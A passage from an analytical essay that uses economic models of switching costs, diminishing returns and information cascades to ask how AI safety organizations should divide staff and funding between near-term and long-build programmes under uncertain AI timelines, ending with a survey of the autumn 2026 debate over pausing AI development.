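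In the model, the prospect of a warning raises the best rate of spending beforehand, so the result doesn't support holding back until the warning comes. Cook and Corlouer found this somewhat unexpected. One likely reason is that they assume earlier research and influence make last-minute work more productive, while extra money at that stage buys little. Doubling the rate of research spending speeds up research by about 23% in normal times but by less than 4% after the warning. Staff would probably be even harder than money to redeploy at six months' notice.

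### Cheap ways to keep options open

Leaders can also make a later switch easier by committing in stages. Bernanke extends his model to investments that people can make in parts, and finds that the risk of regret grows with the size of the commitment. The case for waiting is therefore weakest when hiring the first few staff. *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* studies projects that a firm builds in stages and can adjust as information arrives. It finds that a firm that treats its spending plan as fixed can invest far too much, even when uncertainty is moderate.

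Several measures could help the invented organization while it waits. The figures are again illustrative.

- **Pilots.** Two people spend the year on company policy work. If what they learn would halve the cost of a full switch, this saves 0.5 units with a probability of 0.47, or about 28 staff-months on average. The pilot takes 24 staff-months and does some good in itself. However, two people may be too few to win a company's trust, so a failed pilot says little about how 20 would do.
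- **Cross-training.** Four fellowship staff spend a day a week for six months learning how AI companies make safety decisions. This takes about five staff-months, but they will forget much of it if they don't use it.
- **Short grants and contracts.** One-year commitments to partners leave fewer promises to keep after a switch. The price is more time spent on renewals, and some good people will prefer a job that lasts. Long-build work suffers most, because its participants need to plan years ahead.
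- **A caretaker team.** If the organization does switch, three people could keep a small fellowship running so that it can grow again. This takes 15% of the staff away from near-term work, but it directly reduces the damage from a gap.
- **A cash reserve.** Money set aside for a transition can pay for hiring and overlapping posts at short notice. Until then, it does no safety work.

Each of these is worthwhile only if the organization might change course. At Ord's 0.10, no single reading would change its choice, so it would have little reason to run a pilot to prepare for the next reading.

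## Choosing between a full switch and a gradual shift of resources

A pilot or caretaker team keeps a few people on the programme the organization has otherwise set aside. The leaders could go further by running both programmes all the time and changing how many people work on each as p changes. Whether this is better than a full switch depends on how much each extra person adds to a programme and whether moving ten people costs ten times as much as moving one.

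### How returns determine the mix

Let w be the share of staff on near-term work. In the payoff table, near-term work raises the payoff by up to 8 in the short world (10 instead of 2), and long-build work raises it by up to 4 in the later world (8 instead of 4). All the numbers for the organization are illustrative.

If returns are constant, each person adds as much as the one before. Moving one of the 20 staff to near-term work gains 8/20 in the short world and loses 4/20 in the later one. If that is a good trade for one person, it is equally good for the other 19. The whole staff should do near-term work when p is above the break-even credence of 1/3 and long-build work when it is below. Splitting the staff gives a weighted average of the two results. At p = 0.45, near-term work is worth 6.7, long-build work 5.3 and an even split 6.0.

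Returns probably diminish in practice. The first person who works on company policy can approach the company most willing to listen, while the tenth has to try companies that rarely reply. A square root is a simple way to represent this, since a quarter of the staff then achieve half as much as all of them would. The extra value is 8√w in the short world and 4√(1 − w) in the later one, so the expected extra value is:

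A√w + B√(1 − w), where A = 8p and B = 4(1 − p)

The best mix is the one at which moving one more person in either direction gains nothing. This happens when A/(2√w) = B/(2√(1 − w)), which gives:

w = A²/(A² + B²)

At p = 1/3, programmes A and B are equally valuable, so the best mix is an even split. The organization achieves 3.33 whatever it does. An even split adds 3.77, which is 41% more than the 2.67 added by putting everyone on either programme, so the total rises by 18%, from 6 to 7.10. The even split does fairly well in both worlds, achieving 7.7 out of a possible 10 in the short-timelines world and 6.8 out of 8 in the later one.

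The gain is much smaller when p is far from 1/3. At p = 0.60, the best mix has 90% of staff on near-term work and beats a full commitment by only 0.26. Running two programmes also takes extra management, which could easily cancel a gain that small.

The square root is only a guess. If the extra value grows as w^k instead, the ratio of near-term to long-build staff is:

w/(1 − w) = (A/B)^(1/(1 − k))

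These are the best near-term shares for several values of k as the organization's credence changes. The last column gives the total movement, where 1 means the whole staff changes programme once.

| k | April 2025 (p = 0.45) | December 2025 (0.27) | April 2026 (0.35) | August 2026 (0.38) | November 2026 (0.60) | Total movement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 67% | 39% | 53% | 57% | 83% | 0.71 |
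| 0.5 (square root) | 73% | 35% | 54% | 60% | 90% | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 92% | 18% | 59% | 73% | Nearly 100% | 1.55 |
| 1 (constant returns) | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.00 |

With square-root returns, the organization's staff moves over the whole period add up to slightly less than one full switch. With constant returns, it makes two full switches, as it did under the single-threshold rule. Reweighting therefore greatly reduces staff moves only if returns diminish substantially.

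With square-root returns, the best share of staff for near-term work is higher than p, the credence in short timelines, when p is above 0.20 and lower when p is below 0.20. Ord recommends in *Broad Timelines* that governments, academics and civil society hedge by giving short timelines somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify. But at Ord's p of 0.10, the square-root formula gives a share of only 5%, or one person. The logarithmic returns in Cotton-Barratt's model diminish faster and give a share of A/(A + B), or 18%. How much to hedge therefore depends on how valuable the first few people are, as well as on p.

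### When a small team achieves nothing

The square root makes the first person on a programme the most valuable. This is wrong for work that needs several people before it produces anything. A fellowship needs someone to select applicants, someone to find supervisors and someone to run it from day to day. Suppose that each programme adds nothing until it has six people, and follows the square-root formula from then on:

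| p | Best use of the 20 staff |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.13 | Everyone on long-build work |
| 0.13 to 0.25 | Six people on near-term work |
| 0.25 to 0.43 | The mix given by the formula |
| 0.43 to 0.63 | Six people on long-build work |
| Above 0.63 | Everyone on near-term work |

The organization shifts resources gradually when p is in the middle of its range but has to make abrupt shifts near the ends. For example, when p passes 0.63, it should close the long-build programme and move all six people at once, because a team of five would achieve nothing.

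The minimum of six people per programme matters less to a larger organization. With 100 staff, six people are 6% of the total, and both programmes are worth running at any p between 0.06 and 0.80. An organization of ten can't give each programme six people, so it must put everybody on one programme, with a break-even credence of 1/3.

Investors have a similar problem when each trade has a fixed cost. In *Goal-based portfolio selection with fixed transaction costs* (2025), an investor might expect to gain by selling most of a large stock holding. But the small remainder would probably earn too little to repay the cost of the trade, even though the stock has a positive expected return.

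### What it costs to move people

Economists have studied gradual moves most thoroughly for investors who want to keep a certain share of their wealth in stocks. Price changes keep pushing the share away from its target, and every trade that restores it costs money. Muhle-Karbe, Reppen and Soner (2016), in *A Primer on Portfolio Choice with Small Transaction Costs*, compare three kinds of cost, and each has a counterpart in staffing:

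- **Proportional costs** rise in line with the amount traded. The investor should do nothing while the share stays within a certain range, and trade just enough to return to the edge when it leaves. This applies to an organization if each person who changes programme needs the same amount of retraining.
- **Fixed costs** are the same for a small trade and a large one. The investor should trade rarely, and go straight to the target when they do. A strategy review, or a new agreement with the main funder, is a cost of this kind.
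- **Quadratic costs** are tiny for small trades and prohibitive for large ones. The investor should always be moving towards the target, but slowly. This fits an organization whose experienced staff can train one newcomer easily but not ten at once.

The range in which an investor should do nothing is surprisingly wide. Davis and Norman worked out its boundaries for proportional costs in *Portfolio Selection with Transaction Costs* (1990). Muhle-Karbe and colleagues give an approximate formula for its half-width when the ideal share is π, the cost is a fraction λ of each trade, and γ measures the investor's dislike of risk:

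half-width ≈ (3/(2γ) × π² × (1 − π)² × λ)^(1/3)

With an ideal share of 50%, a cost of 1% and γ = 3, the half-width is about 7 percentage points, so the investor should let the share drift between 43% and 57%. If the stock's yearly volatility is 15%, the drift and the trading together lose the investor the equivalent of less than 0.02 percentage points of return a year.

In *Capital Market Equilibrium with Transaction Costs*, first published in 1986, Constantinides (2005) found that investors can cope with large transaction costs by trading much less often, because they lose very little when their holdings differ slightly from the best mix. *Portfolio Choice with Transaction Costs* (2012) gives the same explanation.

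The ideal share in those calculations stays constant, while an AI safety organization's changes whenever p does. Muhle-Karbe and colleagues also studied an investor whose ideal share changes with the expected return on stocks. The range was still wide and the investor still traded much less, but the losses were far larger because the investor missed chances to profit from the changes. An organization's losses will probably be closer to those in this second case.

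### A no-change region for the organization

Suppose moving the whole staff costs 1 unit, as before, and that moving one person costs a twentieth of that. The organization should move someone only if this gains more than it costs over the three-year plan. With square-root returns, that means it should stay put as long as:

−1 < A/(2√w) − B/(2√(1 − w)) < 1

The table shows the shares that satisfy this condition at each date. The last column is for an organization that starts with the best mix and then moves only as far as the edge of the region.

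| Date | p | Best mix | No-change region | Near-term share held |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | 0.45 | 73% | 50–86% | 73% |
| December 2025 | 0.27 | 35% | 17–62% | 62% |
| April 2026 | 0.35 | 54% | 30–75% | 62% |
| August 2026 | 0.38 | 60% | 36–79% | 62% |
| November 2026 | 0.60 | 90% | 78–95% | 78% |

The organization moves 11% of its staff in December and 16% the following November, for a total of 0.27 of a full switch. The total would have been 0.92 if it had adopted the best mix every time. The regions would probably be even wider if the calculation allowed for later reversals, as Dixit's does.

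If the cost is fixed, the organization makes fewer, larger changes. Suppose every change costs 0.25 units, or about 30 staff-months, however many people move. In December, cutting the share of staff on near-term work from 73% to 35% gains 0.27 over three years, just enough to justify the move. The share then stays at 35% until November, when it jumps to 90%. If the fixed cost were 0.30, the organization would keep the share at 73% throughout, because no change would gain that much. *Asymptotics for Fixed Transaction Costs* (2013) describes the same contrast for investors, who should make a limited number of large trades when costs are fixed and many small ones when costs are proportional.

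The next table compares several rules over the 19 months up to the November forecast. It uses square-root returns and proportional costs, and values each month's work at the credence the leaders held at the time.

| Rule | Extra value | Lost in moving | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the leading programme (one threshold) | 1.69 | 2.00 | −0.31 |
| Best mix after every forecast | 2.09 | 0.62 | 1.47 |
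| Near-term programme throughout (two thresholds) | 1.60 | 0 | 1.60 |
| Mix with a no-change region | 2.08 | 0.11 | 1.97 |
| 73% near-term throughout | 2.05 | 0 | 2.05 |

The organization does best by choosing a reasonable mix in April 2025 and leaving it alone. Adopting the best mix after every forecast is worse than never doing any long-build work, because the moves lose more than they gain. This comparison is biased towards inaction, since the evidence reversed and a move made in August had only three months to produce benefits. Still, it suggests that most of the benefit of reweighting comes from having a mix in the first place rather than from adjusting it.

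Another line of research studies bandit problems, named after slot machines, in which a gambler learns how well each machine pays only by playing it. In 1974, Gittins and Jones showed that the gambler can solve this by giving each machine a score based only on its own record and always playing the machine with the highest score. The solution assumes that changing machines is free. In *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index* (1994), Banks and Sundaram wrote that it was hard to imagine a relevant economic decision where that was true.

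Switching costs make the problem intractable in general. *A Faster Index Algorithm and a Computational Study for Bandits* describes a partial solution that gives each project two scores, one for continuing it and one for switching to it. This resembles having separate thresholds for leaving a programme and returning to it.

As in the comparison with slot machines, an organization could also keep a team on each programme to find out how well each works. It would learn whether companies adopt its procedures or whether former fellows stay in the field, and could correct the payoff table. It would learn nothing extra about p, because it gets the same evidence about timelines whichever programme it runs.

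### How fast a large funder should spend

A funder can shift resources more smoothly than an employer, because it can change its spending each year without retraining anyone. Cook and Corlouer (2022) model a single funder that controls all the money for AI safety and chooses each year how much to spend on research, how much to spend on influence over AI developers, and how much to save.

Spending adds to a stock of research and a stock of influence, with strongly diminishing returns. Doubling the spending rate increases the growth of influence by only 15%, and the growth of research by somewhat more. Research loses about 3% of its value a year as it becomes less relevant, while influence has a half-life of under three years and gets more expensive as other groups compete for it. Savings earn 20% a year at first, falling towards 8.5%.

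The two stocks combine into a measure of preparedness. The chance that AGI goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness, so extra preparedness helps little at first, then a lot, then little again. The best schedule maximizes the discounted probability that AGI goes well, at a discount rate of 2% a year.

Cook and Corlouer ran the model for three median AGI arrival dates and three levels of difficulty. If AGI had arrived in 2022, the chance of success would have been 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. Each cell shows the best average spending rate for 2022–2030, as a share of the funder's money per year, followed by how much better the best schedule is than spending a constant 4%.

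| Median date of AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 25%, gain of 38% | 30%, gain of 39% | 35%, gain of 12% |
| 2040 | 18%, gain of 18% | 12%, gain of 15% | 8%, gain of 6% |
| 2050 | 15%, gain of 12% | 10%, gain of 12% | 5%, gain of 2% |

The rates are approximate, and Cook and Corlouer's discussion gives slightly different ones for the hard cases. It also gives a gain of about 30% in the central case, twice the figure in their table. The best schedule is generally 5–15% better than spending only the interest.

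The harder the problem, the faster a funder should spend if AGI is close, and the more slowly if it is far away. The S-shaped curve is probably the reason. A funder on the flat early part of the curve gains little by spending now, much as a team below a minimum size achieves little. If the funder has time, it does better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part. Cook and Corlouer found the same pattern when they changed the funder's starting budget. With a tenth of the money, the funder should save first, and with ten times as much, it should spend a far larger share at once.

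The curve can even make the less likely timeline the better bet. Cook and Corlouer found a case where the funder should save for a late AGI arrival even though the median date is 2030. It required only a 0.1% chance of success if AGI came immediately, a low discount rate, and research that could largely replace influence. They concluded that such bets on long timelines are rarely justified. The opposite bet, spending fast even though the median is 2050, can make sense if influence is essential and quickly getting more expensive.

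The version of the model based on a community's capacity is closer to the position of an organization with staff. In that version, the community should at first use up at most about 3% of its capacity a year if the median AI timeline is 2040 or 2050, but if the median is 2030, it should use 5–10%.

These results depend heavily on knowing how hard AI safety is. In a later extension, Cook let nearly all the inputs vary at random and looked for schedules that did well on average. The best constant rate was only 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage schedule was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. Cook used few samples, so these figures are preliminary, but they are near the bottom of the 5–35% range. A funder that is unsure of the difficulty should therefore be wary of copying the more extreme rates.

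An earlier model, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, also found that a funder should spend faster if AGI is closer, but its best rate never exceeded about 5% a year. The rate peaked at 3% for a median AGI date around 2050, and was 5% for the first decade when the median was ten years away. Much of the difference from Cook and Corlouer's model comes from how the two treat unspent money. In the earlier model, money left over after AGI goes well can still do good, whereas in Cook and Corlouer's it is worth nothing. The earlier model's first draft also gave leftover money no value, and it led to much faster spending, in some conditions 100% of the budget. A funder should therefore decide whether it expects to have any use for its money after AGI before comparing spending rates.

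Cook and Corlouer think the biggest weakness of their model is that it leaves out research by outsiders, especially for long timelines. It also leaves out the possibility that spending could delay AGI, keeps the rate of diminishing returns fixed, and needs about 40 inputs. More than half of the wealth behind the starting budget belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed a few weeks after Cook and Corlouer published. Money grows smoothly in the model, so the model couldn't represent a loss like that. Its dates are also outdated, as are those in Cook's later analysis.

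### Who should specialize

A common view is that individuals and small organizations should pick a date and plan to finish their part of the work by then, while large funders should spread their money over the whole range of possible dates. On this view, someone who expects AI soon can work entirely on company policy and still want funders to pay for a safety community in China.

Ord similarly argues in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that the safety community and governments should make sure somebody is working on each period when AGI might plausibly arrive, but that individuals don't all have to hedge. He thinks people who can achieve something now should carry on, and those with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years shouldn't abandon it. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord says funders, career advisers and movement builders should think about the overall mix of work.

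The shape of returns supports this division of labour. A group of 20 is too small to use up a field's best opportunities, so it avoids much of the diminishing returns that a large funder faces. If its own returns are also close to constant, it should put everyone on one programme. A minimum team size also favours concentration, as do fixed costs, which matter most to small actors. In *Optimal Consumption and Investment with Fixed and Proportional Transaction Costs* (2016), fixed costs are the main consideration for investors with little wealth, and proportional costs are the main one for those with a lot. A small organization should therefore expect to make large changes rarely, while a large funder should expect to make small changes often.

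A funder's returns may diminish more slowly if AI arrives later. Forethought points out that once AI can do a particular job, a funder could pay for as many AI workers as it liked, all equally skilled, without having to search for candidates. It would then be easier to spend large sums well on a single kind of work.

One objection to picking a date is that it hides the distribution behind it. People whose dates differ by two years may have similar probabilities, and so may not need different plans. If Ord's whole distribution moved two years later, the chance of transformative AI by 2031 would fall from 20% to 10%, and the chance by most other years would change by less. Changes of that size rarely justify a new strategy. The objection is weaker for narrower forecasts. The same shift in Kokotajlo's March distribution would lower the chance of arrival by a given date between 2029 and 2033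 by about 17 percentage points.

Another objection is that planning around a fixed date encourages gambles. Anyone who is sure AI will arrive by 2030 has little reason to care how a risky plan would affect the field in 2035. But too much caution is also a mistake when time may be short. Suppose a funder can start a badly needed organization now with founders who would achieve 60% of what ideal founders would, or wait two years for the ideal ones. If waiting achieves nothing on a short timeline, and success is worth the same whenever AI arrives, the funder should wait only if it is more than 60% confident that there will be time.

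A small organization that can run only one programme can still use the whole distribution of timelines to choose that programme and a date, by working out which choice has the highest expected value. The calculation takes an afternoon, and the result will often differ from the plan that fits the median year. Supporters of picking a date also argue that planning for a whole distribution takes more resources than a small organization has, but this objection applies only to running two programmes.

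### Moving too late and spreading too thin

The main danger of relying on full switches is that they come late. An organization that keeps everyone on long-build work until p passes 0.417 has nobody with experience of AI companies when it switches. In the version of the credence path with the deeper dip, it would have switched all 20 people in November 2026. If transformative AI arrived at the end of 2027, they would have had little more than a year in a programme that can take two years to produce results. An organization following the square-root mix would already have had 12 people on near-term work in August, and they could have trained the next six.

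Reweighting fails when it leaves a programme with too few people to be useful. In December 2025, the square-root formula puts seven people on near-term work. If the programme needs eight, those seven add nothing, and the expected extra value is 2.35, compared with 2.92 from closing the near-term programme. Leaders are especially likely to make this mistake when they disagree, because giving each faction a small team avoids conflict whether or not the team is large enough to be useful.

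Leaders can check whether a team is too small by asking it what it would achieve with twice as many people. If it would achieve more than twice as much, the team is probably below its useful size, and the leaders should either enlarge it or close it. If it would achieve only slightly more, the next person they hire should probably go to the other programme.

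## Allowing for other organizations that switch at the same time

A small organization that puts all its staff on one programme relies on somebody else to run the other one. If its peers read the same news and use the same rule for switching, they may all abandon the other programme at once. This is correlated switching, in which many organizations change strategy together because they respond to the same evidence or to each other.

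### Ten organizations with one threshold

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the field consists of ten organizations like the one in the running example. All ten run long-build programmes, hold the same credence p and switch when p passes 0.417. Each assumes constant returns because it considers only its own work. But ten organizations are enough to use up the best opportunities, so the field's total returns grow only with the square root of effort, as they did inside the single organization.

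Let the payoff table now describe the whole field. At p = 0.417, near-term work adds 3.33 if all ten organizations do it (8 × 0.417), and long-build work adds 2.33 if all ten do it (4 × 0.583). The square-root formula then gives a best near-term share of:

3.33²/(3.33² + 2.33²) = 67%

That mix adds 4.07. But the near-term share jumps from 0% to 100% as p passes the threshold, so the field loses about 43% of the attainable extra value just before the jump and 18% just after it.

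| Organizations on near-term work | Extra value at p = 0.417 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 3.27 |
| 4 | 3.92 |
| 7 | 4.07 |
| 9 | 3.90 |
| 10 | 3.33 |

The first organization to switch adds 0.93 to the field's gain, and the tenth reduces that gain by 0.57. Each switch also loses 0.1 on the same scale, so ten switches gain 1.0 and lose 1.0, leaving the field no better off. If only four organizations had switched, the field would have gained 1.58 and lost 0.4. A fifth switch would have gained slightly less than the 0.1 it lost.

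The threshold of 0.417 is right if the ten organizations can only switch together. If they can switch separately, the first should switch when p reaches 0.11, and the last should wait until p reaches 0.81.

The loss shrinks as p rises further above the threshold. At 0.60, the leaders' estimate after METR's report, the field loses only 5% if every organization does near-term work. An organization confident that p is that high has little reason to worry that too many others have switched to it.

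### Why organizations move together

Shared evidence can lead organizations to switch together even if they ignore each other. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues all settled on 2027, although their August forecasts had been years apart. Mowshowitz lists others who revised their views at about the same time, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thought AI could take over within six to 12 months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Ten organizations with different credences would pass the same threshold at different times, which protects against all of them switching at once. A report that brings their credences closer together weakens that protection, even if everyone interprets it correctly.

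Deference works differently, because people treat somebody else's conclusion as evidence. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) show how this can make a group ignore most of what its members know. In an information cascade, people choose one after another and see earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. At some point the best choice is to copy earlier people, whatever one's own evidence suggests.

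Suppose the ten organizations choose in turn, each starting from p = 1/3 with no switching cost. Each gets a private reading of "fast" or "slow" from its own contacts at AI companies, and the reading is right 80% of the time. As before, "fast" multiplies the odds of a short timeline by four and "slow" divides them by four. An organization that ends up at exactly 1/3 follows its own reading.

| Organization | Its own reading | What it infers from earlier choices | Its p | Its choice |
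| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Fast | Nothing | 0.67 | Near-term |
| Second | Fast | One "fast" reading | 0.89 | Near-term |
| Third | Slow | Two "fast" readings | 0.67 | Near-term |
| Fourth | Slow | Two "fast" readings | 0.67 | Near-term |

The third organization would have chosen near-term work with either reading, so the fourth learns nothing from its choice. The same is true of every later choice. If the remaining six readings are also "slow", all ten organizations choose near-term work because of two readings, although the ten readings together would have put p close to zero.

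If AI is in fact far off, a cascade like this leads the field to the wrong choice about 6% of the time. If the organizations pooled all ten readings and followed the majority, tossing a coin for ties, they would be wrong about 2% of the time. Cascades are also fragile. After the first two choices, a single published "slow" reading would bring the next organization with a "slow" reading back to 1/3, and it would again follow its own evidence.

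Real organizations can ask each other for reasons, so a pure cascade is unlikely. Something close to one seems plausible when leaders learn that three respected groups have moved to policy work but not why.

A shared funder can cause organizations to switch together without changing anyone's mind. Funding for AI safety has sometimes been very concentrated, as it was before FTX collapsed. If a dominant funder judges every application by whether the work will produce results within two years, its grantees will move to near-term programmes even if their own credences stay at 0.20. But concentrated funding can also prevent the problem, because a funder that looked at all ten organizations together could pay for seven near-term programmes and three long-build ones.

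These causes look the same from outside, but dated records of each organization's credence would help to distinguish them. If the credence rose before the leaders heard about anyone else's decision, that suggests they were responding to evidence. If it rose only afterwards, that suggests deference. If the organization switched while its credence stayed the same, the most likely cause is money.

### How scientific communities divide their work

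In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher of science Kitcher (1990) studied a similar problem, in which scientists must choose between two methods. If everyone picks the method more likely to succeed, nobody tries the other, although a few of them might achieve more by trying it. Kitcher argued that ambition can draw some scientists to the less popular method, because they would share the credit for success with fewer people.

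This works well in the example. Suppose that at p = 0.417 the organizations running a programme share the credit for its extra value equally. With seven organizations on near-term work and three on long-build work, each near-term organization gets 0.40 and each long-build organization gets 0.43. Any organization that changed sides would get only 0.37, so organizations that cared only about credit would settle on this mix, which is the best one. However, funders and colleagues would have to credit the three long-build organizations while most of the field believed that AI was close, and they may well reward the popular programme instead.

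*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2010) studies how communication affects the division of work. In the model, scientists repeatedly choose between two treatments without knowing which is better, and see their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. If everyone sees all the results, a few unlucky early ones can lead the whole community to abandon the better treatment, and nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Communities with fewer connections learn more slowly but get the right answer more often. Zollman's historical example is the correct theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which researchers largely dropped after a large study in 1954 failed to find the bacteria.

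*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that this effect appears only when the problem is hard, meaning that there are few scientists, each gathers little data at a time, and one option is only slightly better than the other. In easier cases, more communication speeds up learning without making the community less accurate.

AI safety resembles the hard cases, since a policy group may approach two companies in a year and learn only whether each said yes. But these results concern evidence that people get only by doing the work, so they apply to the payoff table, where nobody learns whether fellowships produce good researchers without running some. The results apply much less to p, because an organization gets evidence about timelines whichever programme it runs.

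### The arguments of autumn 2026

Eight days after METR's report, Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, called for a large common move. Without a slowdown, Jurkovic thought the median date for superintelligence might be early 2028, and that in many worlds avoiding catastrophe would require a pause or very cautious pacing within six to 12 months. Most nontechnical safety workers were not doing anything likely to pay off by then, so Jurkovic urged them to do one of three things:

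- persuade AI companies to slow down or pause without government involvement
- lobby California for a law or executive order to the same effect
- lobby Congress or the Trump administration, but only after an incident about ten times as severe as the one involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models

Jurkovic wanted outside technical groups to measure AI progress and look for evidence of danger, and wanted some people to keep working on control and alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend).

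If Jurkovic is right about the date, the ten-organization example supports most of this, since the best near-term share is already 90% at p = 0.60. The danger comes from a whole field adopting a credence that one person may soon revise, and Jurkovic has already revised twice. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, published in December 2024, gave a median of 2027 for AGI and drew on workshops with about 50 participants. A note added in February 2026 moved the median to the end of 2029 because the earlier predictions had been somewhat too bullish. Nine months later, Jurkovic moved the dates earlier again. If the field thinks the right value of p is equally likely to be 0.80 or 0.10, it should act on 0.45, which means about three organizations in ten should stay with long-build work.

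If organizations closed programmes that take a long time to build so that their staff could campaign for a pause, and the campaign succeeded, those programmes would become more valuable.

Well before November, some people thought the field leaned too far towards short timelines. Ord believed people already working on AI safety were hedging strongly against an early arrival and might even be betting on it, but he wasn't sure because it is hard to see the whole mix of work. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi argues more firmly that the field overemphasizes plans that help only if AGI arrives within ten years.

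In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), who co-wrote *AI 2027*, makes a similar complaint about a different choice. He groups the field's strategies into two plans. Plan A is a global pause, perhaps lasting decades, which would need public awareness, informed politicians and technology to verify a treaty. Plan C is for a world in which the race continues. The companies that take alignment seriously would pause together when they are close to superintelligence, use their lead over less careful rivals to do alignment research, and release their AI at the last possible moment. This plan needs careful companies that have both a lead and good alignment teams.

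Alexander says most people prepared for Plan C until about 2023, when ChatGPT got the public's attention and the field rightly put more effort into Plan A. He thinks "the pendulum has swung too far" and that newcomers don't know anyone ever considered Plan C. His essay argues against the view that careful companies should stop even if their rivals don't, and that their employees should quit. He calls this view SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". He objects that it would give up the chance at Plan C for a tiny improvement, or none, in the chance of Plan A.

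The essay appeared five days before METR's report, so the report can't have caused the swing. If newcomers adopted the prevailing view without hearing the alternative, deference probably contributed.

The published replies disagree with Alexander, and with one another, about several things:

- **Whether every group should support both plans.** Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that the world as a whole should support Plan A and prepare for Plan C, but says it isn't obvious that any particular group should. He also thinks that many of the actions in dispute help both plans.
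- **Whether a unilateral pause has to be unconditional.** The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander attacks a strawman. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company pause first, move its researchers to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody follows.
- **Whether careful companies need their lead.** Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sides with Alexander. A company with a lead can afford to delay or to spend more on monitoring, and if it paused, riskier rivals would catch up. Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, which Decker discloses while saying that his views are independent.
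- **What happens if everyone reasons this way.** Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, argues that Plan C amounts to racing, since each side believes it is the good one and should get there first. Buterin wants people to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, and thinks AI circles in the Bay Area have drifted away from that.

Alexander replied to Buterin that a mutual pause is his first choice, but that failing to get one doesn't oblige the better side to surrender. As a comparison, he said he wouldn't ask Ukraine to stop fighting on the grounds that war is evil. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes this reply and offers other analogies. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow Mexico's government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether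 a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

The two sets of analogies differ over whether the better competitor adds to the danger, and the argument for spreading effort also depends on this. In the example, three long-build organizations help the field because their work does good. If work at a leading AI company speeds up a race that could kill everyone, as Buterin and Pace fear, the fact that it is neglected is no reason to do more of it. But the field loses a great deal by abandoning that work if it mainly makes the leader safer, as Alexander and Decker think.

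People also disagree about what the field currently believes. Alexander sees a consensus for SURA, and Mowshowitz denies that there is one. *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), published ten days after Alexander's essay, describes people who worry about regulating AI too much. *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026) reports that substantial money and effort go to both. These people may know different parts of the field. An organization that wants to know which work its peers are neglecting would do better to count staff and grants than to rely on its impression of the debate.

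### When moving together is right

Some campaigns achieve nothing until enough groups join. Suppose near-term work adds nothing until six of the ten organizations do it, and is otherwise unchanged. If four organizations switched at p = 0.417, the field's extra value would fall from 2.33 to 1.81, because they would give up long-build work and gain nothing. If six switched, it would rise to 4.06. No organization should switch first unless it expects at least five others to follow, so if organizations switch one at a time, the field may never start.

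Passing a law in California might require a minimum of this kind, since a few advocates may be unable to overcome organized opposition. Persuading companies may take fewer people, because one trusted person inside a company can sometimes achieve a lot.

Short windows also favour switching together. If seven organizations switched one at a time, a month apart, the last would begin after six months, when Jurkovic's window might already be closing. Waiting to see the first few organizations' results would take even longer. But neither argument requires all ten to switch, since even in the example with a minimum of six, seven organizations achieve more than ten would.

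### Remedies and what they cost

The organizations could stagger their thresholds. In the original example, with switching costs included, the ten organizations should switch at 0.11, 0.25, 0.32, 0.38, 0.43, 0.48, 0.53, 0.58, 0.65 and 0.81. The table compares these staggered thresholds with the common threshold as p rises. It excludes switching costs, which are higher under the common threshold once p passes 0.417.

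| p | Near-term organizations, common threshold | Extra value | Near-term organizations, staggered thresholds | Extra value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 0 | 2.80 | 2 | 3.58 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 2.40 | 4 | 3.88 |
| 0.45 | 10 | 3.60 | 5 | 4.10 |
| 0.60 | 10 | 4.80 | 8 | 5.01 |

Deciding who switches last is difficult. An organization that keeps its long-build programme at p = 0.75 will look stubborn to its board and funders, and its staff may leave for work that feels more urgent. Differences in ability can partly settle the order without any agreement. For example, the new organization with no company contacts already had a break-even credence of 0.80. Thresholds will also spread out somewhat if leaders fill in the payoff table for their own organization instead of borrowing a colleague's. Staggering does harm when a campaign needs a minimum number of groups. At p = 0.417, it would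 leave the field stuck at four.

To avoid a cascade, each organization can write down its credence and its reasons before it hears anyone else's, and all of them can then publish on the same day. This reveals the private readings that a cascade hides. In the example, using those readings cut the error rate from 6% to 2%. Publishing only the final views is less useful. Herd and cousin_it exchanged statements in private, revised them until both were ready to stop, and published only the last pair. They say their positions converged a lot, and the discussion may well have improved both. But readers can't treat the points of agreement as two independent opinions, and would have learned more from seeing the first drafts too.

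Publishing credences has drawbacks too. A published date can damage a group's reputation, as happened with *AI 2027*. Publishing also doesn't correct for shared evidence, because ten credences that rose after the same METR report contain little more information than one.

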